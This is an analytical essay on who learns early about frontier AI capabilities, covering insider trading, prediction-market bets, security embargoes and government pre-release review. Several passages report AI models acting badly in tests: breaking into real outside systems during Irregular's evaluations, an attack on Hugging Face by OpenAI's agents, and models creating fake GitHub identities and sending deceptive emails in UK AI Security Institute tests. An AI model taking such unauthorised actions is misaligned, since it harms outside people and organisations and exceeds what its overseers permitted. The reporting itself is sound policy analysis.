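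Proving that someone traded on private knowledge is harder. Senators attended a closed briefing on the new coronavirus on 24 January 2020. On 13 February Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate's Intelligence Committee, and his wife sold shares worth about $630,000 to $1.7 million, a week before the market began to collapse. Burr said he had relied on public news reports. The Justice Department ended its investigation in January 2021 without charges, and the SEC took no action either. The Justice Department had also dropped inquiries into three other senators.

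The date of a trade would matter just as much in AI. An official who learned about Mythos in a briefing and sold CrowdStrike shares on 25 March would have been trading on secret information. If he had sold on 30 March, he could have said he had read about it in *Fortune*. The STOCK Act gives officials up to 45 days to report a trade, so the public might not have learned of the sale until May.

Officials can also pass the news on. In February 2020, White House economists speaking privately to the board of the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, sounded less certain than the president that the coronavirus was under control. A board member who advised hedge funds wrote a memo about their remarks. *The New York Times* reported that October that the memo had spread among investors, some of whom bet that the market would fall. If the economists wanted nothing in return, their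 remarks did not count as tipping under *Dirks*, even though some investors heard a more worrying account than the public did.

*United States v. Blaszczak* made such cases even harder. David Blaszczak, a consultant who had worked for the US agency that runs Medicare, learned of its planned payment cuts from an employee there and told a hedge fund, which bet against the companies affected. A jury acquitted the defendants of ordinary insider trading, which required proof of a personal benefit, but convicted several under other fraud laws. In 2022 an appeals court ruled two to one that an agency's plans for a regulation are not property, which undid most of the convictions.

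An official who tells a fund that the government is about to restrict a model could cite *Blaszczak* in his defense against those other fraud charges. That defense would be weaker if he revealed the developer's own test results, because the Supreme Court held in 1987 that a business's confidential information is property. If he gave a friend either kind of information to trade on, *Salman* would apply and ordinary insider trading law would probably be enough.

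### A researcher tells an evaluator and nobody trades

Insider trading law doesn't apply to a researcher who gives METR confidential test results if nobody trades, though the researcher's employer may strongly object to the disclosure.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared information with an outside AI safety organisation.

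Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Korbak said OpenAI gave only a verbal reason for the dismissal, which was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

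The three researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the researchers also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

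OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its policies, but it did not give details or link the firings to METR, so outsiders can't tell which side is right. Both could be partly right if Korbak told METR things that OpenAI considered outside the job. A month earlier, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had written to OpenAI that the company might have limited the independent audit. The letter makes the researchers' fears about access more plausible, but it isn't evidence about why OpenAI fired them.

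Whistleblower rules would give these researchers only limited help, because US law mainly protects people who report to the government. The SEC forbids companies, including private ones, from using confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to it. It also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Neither the SEC's rules nor the California act covers reports to a private evaluator.

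In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

The researcher in this case commits no insider trading, but her employer can probably dismiss her if she told METR more than the employer had authorised. A researcher whose job includes briefing METR has a better argument against dismissal than one who approaches METR unasked. Either would have clearer legal protection if she took the same results to the attorney general, who may be less able than METR to understand them.

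### How developers restrict their staff's trading

Most listed companies let ordinary employees sell shares in a window after each earnings report, when the public has just received the latest figures. This works badly for AI developers because test results can come at any time, and hundreds of people may be using an unreleased model when the window opens.

Anthropic was therefore considering a stricter system for all its staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO*, which relays a July 2026 report by The Information. Employees would have to sell shares under 10b5-1 plans, named after the SEC rule that allows them. An employee sets the dates, amounts and prices while she has no inside information, and can then sell on schedule even if she later learns something important. Other companies usually reserve such plans for top executives and some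 finance and legal staff. Reuters could not learn whether Anthropic had decided.

Under the SEC's rule, executives must wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, and other employees must wait 30 days. If the finance chief's sale of 27 November was part of such a plan, the plan had to exist by the end of August, long before Amodei's essay about the training delay. Even with a plan, an executive has an advantage over other staff because he can influence when the company announces news.

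*Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's 10 November filing listed later dates on which additional restricted shares might become eligible for resale. These limits and the preset plans apply only to Anthropic's own shares, so stopping an employee from betting against a security company requires a different rule.

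### Bets on release dates

She could also use a prediction market, where people bet on questions such as whether a company will release a model by a certain date. In December 2025, a handful of accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total, Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

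OpenAI has fired at least one employee over trades on prediction markets, but it did not name the person or describe the bets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting *Wired*, also reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions around OpenAI events since March 2023, many of them concerning release dates. The analysts looked at signs such as account age and bet size, which can't distinguish insiders from lucky gamblers.

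These bets aren't shares, so US prosecutors have turned to the Commodity Exchange Act, which has its own ban on fraud. In May 2026 they charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" to bet about $2.75 million on Google-related markets in late 2025, and made about $1.2 million. He bet on which celebrities would top Google's annual search rankings, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026). Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that Spagnuolo asked the court in September to dismiss the charges. If the prosecution succeeds, the same reasoning should cover an engineer who bets on a secret release date.

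Auditors may have given in to the same temptation. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes the closest known parallel to an AI evaluator who bets on the company he is testing.

Semafor asked more than 100 companies and firms about their policies and found that few had explicit rules on prediction markets (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). OpenAI was an exception, having changed its policy to ban bets that use its confidential information.

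A model's dangerous capabilities can also decide these bets. According to Struct's *Anthropic Markets*, Polymarket users could bet in April 2026 on whether Anthropic would release a Claude Mythos model by the end of June, and the odds were 25% at one point. Someone who knew the results of the model's hacking tests and how Anthropic planned to respond could have made a better estimate.

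## Embargoes that let a few parties prepare first

Insider trading law limits what people may do with early knowledge of a model. People in computer security customarily use embargoes to limit who gets early knowledge in the first place. Under an embargo, selected parties receive information early and agree to keep it confidential until a set date or event. Anthropic borrowed this practice when it gave Claude Mythos to the partners in Project Glasswing before anyone else.

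### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a company's software. If she publishes it at once, attackers can use it before anyone has a defence. If she keeps quiet, somebody else may find it and use it for years. Most researchers instead follow a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, explained to a US Senate committee. Art Manion managed vulnerability analysis at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that had handled such cases for 30 years. The usual steps are:

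1. The researcher finds the flaw.
2. She reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the product, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
3. The vendor checks that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
4. The vendor writes and tests a repair, and the two sides plan when to publish.
5. They tell the public about the flaw and the repair together, and users install the repair.

A vendor could put off fixing a security flaw indefinitely, so many people who report flaws set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives vendors 90 days and then publishes what it found.

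In principle, those who can reduce the harm hear first. If the flaw is in a component, the finder first tells the company that makes it. The companies that build the component into their own products hear next. In rare cases the vendors also warn large service providers and the people who protect power grids or hospitals. Investors are not included because they can't repair anything.

Even a vendor that can help may hear only shortly before everyone else if it insists on publishing its repairs immediately, because its announcement would expose the other vendors' customers. Every additional party also makes a leak more likely, so an embargo that includes many companies has to be short. Manion thought that the procedure worked well with one finder and one vendor, but that nobody had solved the problem of coordinating many.

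### Meltdown and Spectre

In 2017 researchers at Google and elsewhere independently found a group of flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, in nearly all modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and carries them out early. This leaves traces in the processor's fast memory, from which a malicious program can work out passwords or encryption keys that belong to other programs. Cloud computing companies faced the greatest risk because their customers share machines with strangers.

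| Date | Who heard | How |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Intel, Arm and other affected vendors | Reports from the researchers |
| Within 10 days | Some of Arm's customers | A private warning from Arm |
| Later in 2017 | Microsoft, Amazon, Lenovo, Alibaba and others | Private notice, on dates that are mostly not public |
| November 2017 | Close observers | The first public hints |
| 2 January 2018 | Readers of *The Register*, a British technology site | A news report |
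| 3 January 2018 | The public, the Department of Homeland Security and CERT/CC | Publication, six days early |

Project Zero extended its 90-day deadline, which would have run out by the end of September 2017, to 9 January 2018 because the repairs were so complex. Intel (2018) told a House committee in a letter that it sells components, so it needed computer makers and cloud companies to test the repairs and deliver them to users. It made these customers promise to keep the information confidential until 9 January.

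Intel wrote that it had also planned to brief governments before that date, but that the leak came first. So the US government heard nothing from Intel in the six months after Google's report. Intel mainly argued that it had told only companies that could help. It had judged the danger to industrial control systems to be low because they rarely run outside programs. It thought that telling their operators would have made a leak more likely without speeding up the repairs.

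This argument justifies telling the customers early better than it justifies leaving out the government. The Department of Homeland Security can't redesign a processor, but it advises companies and agencies on how to respond to a flaw, and it needs time to get that advice right. Its first guidance in January linked to an advisory saying that only a new chip would fully remove the flaws, according to *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Fox Business. The department later told people to install the updates.

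Vendors have other reasons not to tell governments about a flaw. A government may be a customer and a regulator, or may use the flaw for spying, and a vendor that tells one government has to decide whether to tell the rest. Microsoft had a programme that warned qualifying governments five days before publication, but the news came out six days early, so that warning would have come a day too late. Over tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of no leaks by the US government's response teams and only a few by organisations that CERT/CC had told in confidence. He had some interest in saying this because his own group had been left out, but his account weakens the claim that officials can't keep such secrets.

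Lenovo and Alibaba are Chinese companies, and a former employee of the National Security Agency told the *Journal* it was a "near certainty" that Beijing knew of their conversations with Intel. Alibaba said the idea that it had told the authorities was baseless, and researchers found no sign of misuse. Still, because Intel chose whom to tell based on their commercial role, it may have informed the Chinese government before the American one.

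The early warning also gave some companies an advantage over their competitors. Soon after the leak, Microsoft, Google and Amazon could say that their cloud customers were largely protected. Joyent, a smaller cloud company, was still catching up weeks later, and its chief technology officer complained that others had had "a six-month head start". Google had found the flaws and also had a cloud business to protect, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* reports that Google described itself to Congress as a neutral finder.

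A long embargo also creates insiders. Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold shares worth about $39 million in November 2017 under a preset plan he had adopted in October, months after Google reported the flaws to Intel. Intel said the sale was unrelated to the flaws, and the SEC brought no case.

### What Congress asked

On 24 January 2018 the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to seven companies about the embargo on the Meltdown and Spectre flaws. It asked who had proposed the embargo, when the companies had told the government's response team and CERT/CC, and whether they had studied the effect on sectors such as healthcare and energy. None of the seven had told either team before the flaws became public, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*.

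The Senate Commerce Committee wrote to twelve companies in February and held a hearing in July, but Intel declined to attend. The committee's chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the government before 3 January, and that Huawei, a Chinese company, was among those informed early. Arm's witness said that Arm had also told the government, but after telling its customers (MeriTalk, 2018).

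Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring the federal government's equipment suppliers to report flaws like Spectre and Meltdown promptly. Senator John Thune hoped for a solution without a law, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). The law firm Wiley Rein later wrote that legislation on disclosure was "far from imminent" (*Senate Committee Probes Vulnerability Disclosure, Eyes Supply Chain Risk*, Wiley Connect).

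The companies changed their behaviour anyway, at least for a while, probably in part because of public criticism. Thune said at the hearing that when researchers found new variants of the flaws, several companies told the government more than a month before publication.

Thune and his House counterpart, Greg Walden, also worried about companies that must test updates at length before installing them. They had good reason, since some of the January updates stopped computers from starting. Manion called the embargo "reasonably successful" overall but thought the vendors had worried too much about leaks and too little about surprising everyone else.

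### A delay that only the attorney general can grant

The companies decided how long to keep Meltdown and Spectre secret. US securities law has a different kind of embargo, which a company can't impose by itself.

A listed company must report a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material, which may be long after it discovers the attack. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to Form 8-K, explains that the company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". On the form, the company must describe the attack's nature, scope, timing and likely effects, but it may leave out technical details that would hinder repairs.

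The company may wait longer only if the attorney general tells the SEC in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The attorney general can allow up to 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances a final 60 on national security grounds. Any delay beyond those 120 days requires a special order from the SEC.

Under its guidelines, the Department of Justice (2023) decides whether to allow a delay based on the danger of publishing the news, not the danger of the attack itself. For example, a filing could encourage more attacks if the attackers used a flaw that nobody can yet fix. The law firm Skadden (2023) notes that a company that wants a delay has to contact the FBI quickly, because the four-day deadline still applies if the attorney general has not answered by then.

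Companies rarely get permission to delay telling the public about a hack. AT&T did in 2024, after hackers took records of calls and texts for nearly all its mobile customers. The company learned of the theft in April. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July.

The rule covers only attacks that endanger the company's own systems or data, so it doesn't require a developer to report discovering that its model can break into other people's computers. If someone stole the model from a listed developer, the developer would probably have to file, but the attorney general could postpone the filing. People would keep buying the shares during the delay without knowing about the theft. The law puts public safety ahead of investors in this case, but an official has to approve the reason and each delay has an end date.

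### Where the comparison with AI fails

An embargo on a software flaw can end when the vendor has a repair, but an AI capability often has no single repair. Glasswing's partners could handle each of the thousands of flaws they found in the usual way, because each flaw had a vendor, but no vendor could fix the ability to find more. Defences against biological weapons, such as vaccines and better screening of DNA orders, take years, and nobody can say when they will be finished. A developer therefore has to choose some other moment to end its embargo.

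A developer that finds a dangerous capability may not have long to choose whom to tell first. Somebody who wants to exploit a chip flaw has to discover it or hear about it, but a rival developer can reach the same AI capability just by training its next model, without knowing that anyone else has. If the leading US companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, an embargo can't give defenders much more time than that, however well everyone keeps the secret.

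A developer that tests its own model is both the finder and the vendor, roles that are usually separate. Project Zero could threaten to publish because it didn't work for Intel. When the developer is the finder, nobody outside can set a deadline, and the developer chooses who hears early.

These parties may be customers or shareholders. Intel's early recipients were also customers, but they got a repair for a product they already owned, while an AI developer's partners may get the use of a new product. Amazon and Google run much of the world's cloud computing, so they would belong among the early recipients even if they owned no shares in Anthropic. An outsider would find it much harder to tell whether a bank or retailer that spends heavily on the developer's models was chosen because of its defences or its spending.

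### Reporting a capability as if it were a flaw

O'Brien and colleagues' *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) tries to adapt the procedure to AI, drawing on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and other organisations. A dual-use capability is one that people can use for harm or for defence. The finder, who might be the developer, a hired evaluator or an independent researcher, reports the capability to a coordinator, preferably a US government office. The coordinator checks how serious it is and passes the report to the defenders who can act on it. Depending on the danger, these could be health officials, other AI companies, cloud providers or companies that make DNA to order.

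O'Brien and colleagues expected such an office to handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies, for about $8 million.

In one invented example, a developer finds partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts the government's cybersecurity agency. The developer tightens its security, and officials use the model to find flaws that need repair. A hostile country builds a similar model a year later, but its attacks have little effect. In the other example, a developer's tool can design biological viruses, and defenders expect others to build a similar tool within six to twelve months. They start work on better DNA screening and on vaccines, which is slower and less certain than repairing the flaws in the first example.

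The plan works only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Both conditions eventually fail, so O'Brien and colleagues want defenders to have as much time as possible before the public hears about the capability. Unlike this plan, Project Zero's deadline also protects the public from a vendor that does nothing. In the cyber example, if defenders wasted the year, the public would be no better protected and still uninformed.

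Developers have reasons not to report dangerous capabilities, including the fear that officials will leak their trade secrets. Testers may even break the law by checking some results, such as whether a model can work out nuclear secrets. No agency is clearly responsible for models that deceive people or act on their own. If a model might escape, the developer may be the main defender because it can shut the model down, so telling others first would do less good than it does for a software flaw.

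AI companies have already set up a narrower arrangement. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group made up of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, which don't include trading shares.

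The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues for keeping such voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports, because companies would tell their competitors less about dangers if doing so also created a duty to tell a regulator. The point about incentives is fair, but the separation means that rivals can hear of a dangerous capability while the government does not, which is what angered the Senate in 2018. The Forum plans to explore sharing with governments later. It reports that the agreement has led to concrete safety improvements but describes none of them, so outsiders can't judge whether the secrecy was worth it.

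### Four developers and one testing firm

In the summer of 2026, four of the Forum's members (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google) had to disclose that some models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities before release, had run the tests for them. Google's incidents happened in May, and Irregular told the affected developers in late July.

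Anthropic suspended such tests on 23 July and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, according to Mercer (2026). It told the public on 30 July. PBS reported that by then Anthropic had contacted, or was still trying to contact, all three organisations its models had entered, and that two of them said they had noticed nothing.

Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) published its account on 4 August. OpenAI mentioned related incidents at other developers but did not name those developers. Meta's disclosure was public by 10 August, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta had named Irregular as the contractor. Google confirmed its own incidents to Bloomberg only in September.

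In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), Constantin counts seven weeks between the first announcement and the last. Irregular then confirmed that all four companies had been describing the same issue. Until then, readers could easily have thought that four companies had separately lost control of their models. Much of the trouble in fact came from one supplier's test environment, which is a different danger and calls for a different response.

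An embargo normally protects people until a flaw is fixed. But *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that Irregular had resolved the issue before the first public disclosure, so it is hard to see how silence after 30 July protected anyone from attack. The companies may have needed time to investigate, and OpenAI wrote in August that Irregular's audit was still under way. This could explain a delay of days or weeks, but OpenAI needed only six days to publish its preliminary findings.

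OpenAI's post also covered a separate incident in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute detected the problem on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. The public learned of it the next day.

Irregular wrote that it had timed its account to follow all its customers' public comments, "out of respect for their respective processes". On 7 August Mercer reported that Irregular would not say whether its tests had affected other developers. Project Zero could have given all four companies one date and then published, but Irregular depended on those companies for its work and let each choose its own date. Irregular has since called for clearer ways to share information between organisations when a test goes wrong.

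## What developers already tell governments before release

Intel could leave governments out of its embargo because no law required it to tell them. AI developers have somewhat less freedom. The European Union and California require them to give officials certain information about their strongest models, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Several large developers have also agreed to let American or British officials test models early.

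The US federal government also once had a compulsory rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training or planning to train a model above a certain size, and to share the results of their safety tests. The rule applied even to models that a company did not plan to release. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes.

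### Duties and agreements in late 2026

Lawmakers measure a model's size by the number of calculations used to train it. The EU's threshold is 10^25, and California's is 10^26.

| Duty or agreement | Trigger | What the developer hands over | When | Who gets it | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notice | Training above the EU threshold | Notice that the model is that large | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing the model will reach it | European Commission | A list of such models |
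| EU Code of Practice: model report | Release in the EU | Risks, test results and safeguards | By release, or up to 15 working days later if an interim report comes first | European AI Office | At most a summary |
| EU Code of Practice: incident report | A serious incident | What happened and why | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53: transparency report | Release of a new model | A summary of the risk assessments | By release | Everyone | Yes, with redactions |
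| SB 53: internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary of the assessment | Every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| SB 53: incident report | A critical safety incident | A report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt | The same office, or in urgent cases the police or another suitable authority | Only in anonymised yearly summaries |
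| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Incidents within 72 hours | New York State | Broadly as in California |
| CAISI agreements | A developer's agreement to take part | Access to the model | Before release, and sometimes after | CAISI | Only if CAISI or the developer publishes |
| UK AI Security Institute | A developer's agreement to take part | Access to the model | Before release, and sometimes after | The institute | Only if the institute or the developer publishes |
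| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | A developer's choice to submit a "covered" model | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Officials from several agencies | No |

### What Europe and the states require

The EU's notice can come before a model has finished training, earlier than anything else in the table, but it covers only the model's size. At that stage the developer may have only a rough forecast of what the model will be able to do, and the Commission learns even less.

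The Commission gets a fuller account around the time of release from developers that signed the Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed it. Meta declined and has to show that it complies in some other way, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for developers' staff. The Code also tells signatories to give outside evaluators enough time with a model, and recommends at least 20 business days before release. An evaluator could therefore spend four weeks testing a model before the Commission's AI Office receives its risk report on the day of release. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as one they have already assessed.

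California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) puts its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone wouldn't make the company disclose anything.

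The state laws can also miss serious incidents. Axios reported in September that they did not cover events like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though many people had feared an AI system would do such a thing. California's definition of an incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way. New York will require faster reports and more detailed frameworks than California, but Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar.

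### Early testing in Washington and London

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share models with the body that is now CAISI. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let it review their models before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). These agreements let officials use a model before the public can, which the European and state laws don't. But a developer that stops the testing loses only the government's goodwill.

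Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, and developers take part voluntarily. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes the institute's role as more institutionalised than the US arrangement.

The institute has also disclosed some awkward results. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the institute's hacking tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, so the figures don't show how often the models would do this for an ordinary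 customer. Both companies had released the models to at least some customers by then, so this was not an early warning, but the public learned of the problem from a government tester within days.

In the US, the public may now hear less. In June the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations until the government had implemented the new executive order, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The Standing is a little-known site, so its report warrants some caution, but it is consistent with the secrecy of what followed.

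### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to set up a procedure within 60 days:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of hacking ability.
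2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get the model early.

All of these steps are voluntary. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release. Just Security, a legal affairs site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress.

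The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Some customers had Mythos by 26 March, for example. If the order had been in force and Anthropic had allowed the full 30 days, officials would have had the model on 24 February, the day most of Anthropic's staff could start using it. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Ninety days before 26 March was in December, when there may have been no finished model to test.

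But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer can comply by giving officials a model on Monday and its partners the same model on Tuesday.

The classified test also measures only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify under the order, although CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement.

### Export controls and the release of GPT-5.6

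On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that this removed the public's access to them. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos 5. Both descriptions can be right, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and a company with millions of users can't easily check each one's nationality.

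The department did not use the new voluntary procedure, which officials were still designing. The phone call from Amazon's chief executive had set off the events that led to the restrictions, so the government did not act only on what the developer had told it. The public could use a Fable model again by 9 November at the latest, when Anthropic released version 5.2.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, in June. It showed the government its plans and what the model could do, and the government asked it to start with a smaller release. On 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes these partners as vetted by the federal government. Altman called the change "bad news" and wrote that the company was working with the government to make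 the model generally available as fast as it could. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

The public thus waited at least twelve days longer than OpenAI had intended, a short delay compared with the months for which Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos. A partner could have scanned some of its own software for flaws in that time, but neither OpenAI nor the government has shown that anyone did.

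### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework around 1 August, as the order required, and went through it with selected companies on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia would know the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, but everyone else has had to rely on leaks.

Axios' sources said that the framework covers closed models, which outsiders can't download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials must keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. People from several parts of the administration take part in the review. Officials reportedly asked companies for models as close to release as possible.

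The sources also said "employees" would have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, in which case a review could slow internal deployment for up to a month. The word could also mean government employees.

The text is still not public. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition asked Trump to publish the text but accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

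In September the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy about the documents. It then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government said it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It does not appear to have published the seven-page framework since. On 3 December the administration and the developers set deadlines for four goals of a separate nonbinding accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

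The government's list of withheld records, which Bot Mutiny summarises, includes 28 messages, nearly all emails, in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. The first dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, and the last from 17 September. So officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework, and they continued after GPT-5.6 was released.

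The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists it had received. If so, an organisation probably has to be a developer's customer to be considered for early access. That would favour large banks and software companies over a rural hospital that buys nothing from the developer, even though the June order names rural hospitals among those that should get help.

### Reasons for the secrecy

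In August a White House official told Axios that the government had no duty to tell everyone about a document merely because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In October the government argued on legal grounds that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and would reveal companies' confidential information and advice to the president. It also relied on a 2015 law that protects information about cyber threats.

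The case for secrecy is stronger for some records than for others. A list of the organisations that hold an unreleased hacking model would help a foreign spy decide where to steal it. Publishing the classified test might let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. Knowing which office a developer should call, or how long the review takes, seems less useful to an enemy.

The national security ground is also hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that exemption covers only properly classified information. The government may have classified the framework later, or classified only parts of it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

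Companies outside the meeting complained that they could not prepare for rules they had not read. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that some might stay out of the reviews for that reason. Stan (2026) argues more broadly in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the framework. Companies that publish their models for download also told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

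The advantage is probably real but smaller than it sounds. Many of the excluded companies have no model strong enough to qualify, and those that publish their models escape the reviews, which could help them catch up. The large companies also don't seem to have learned much from the meeting. Five weeks later, people familiar with the process told Axios that it was still unclear which models counted, and one described the definition as the government telling companies, in effect, "you know what I mean". They said it was also unclear how to approach the government and who would review a model.

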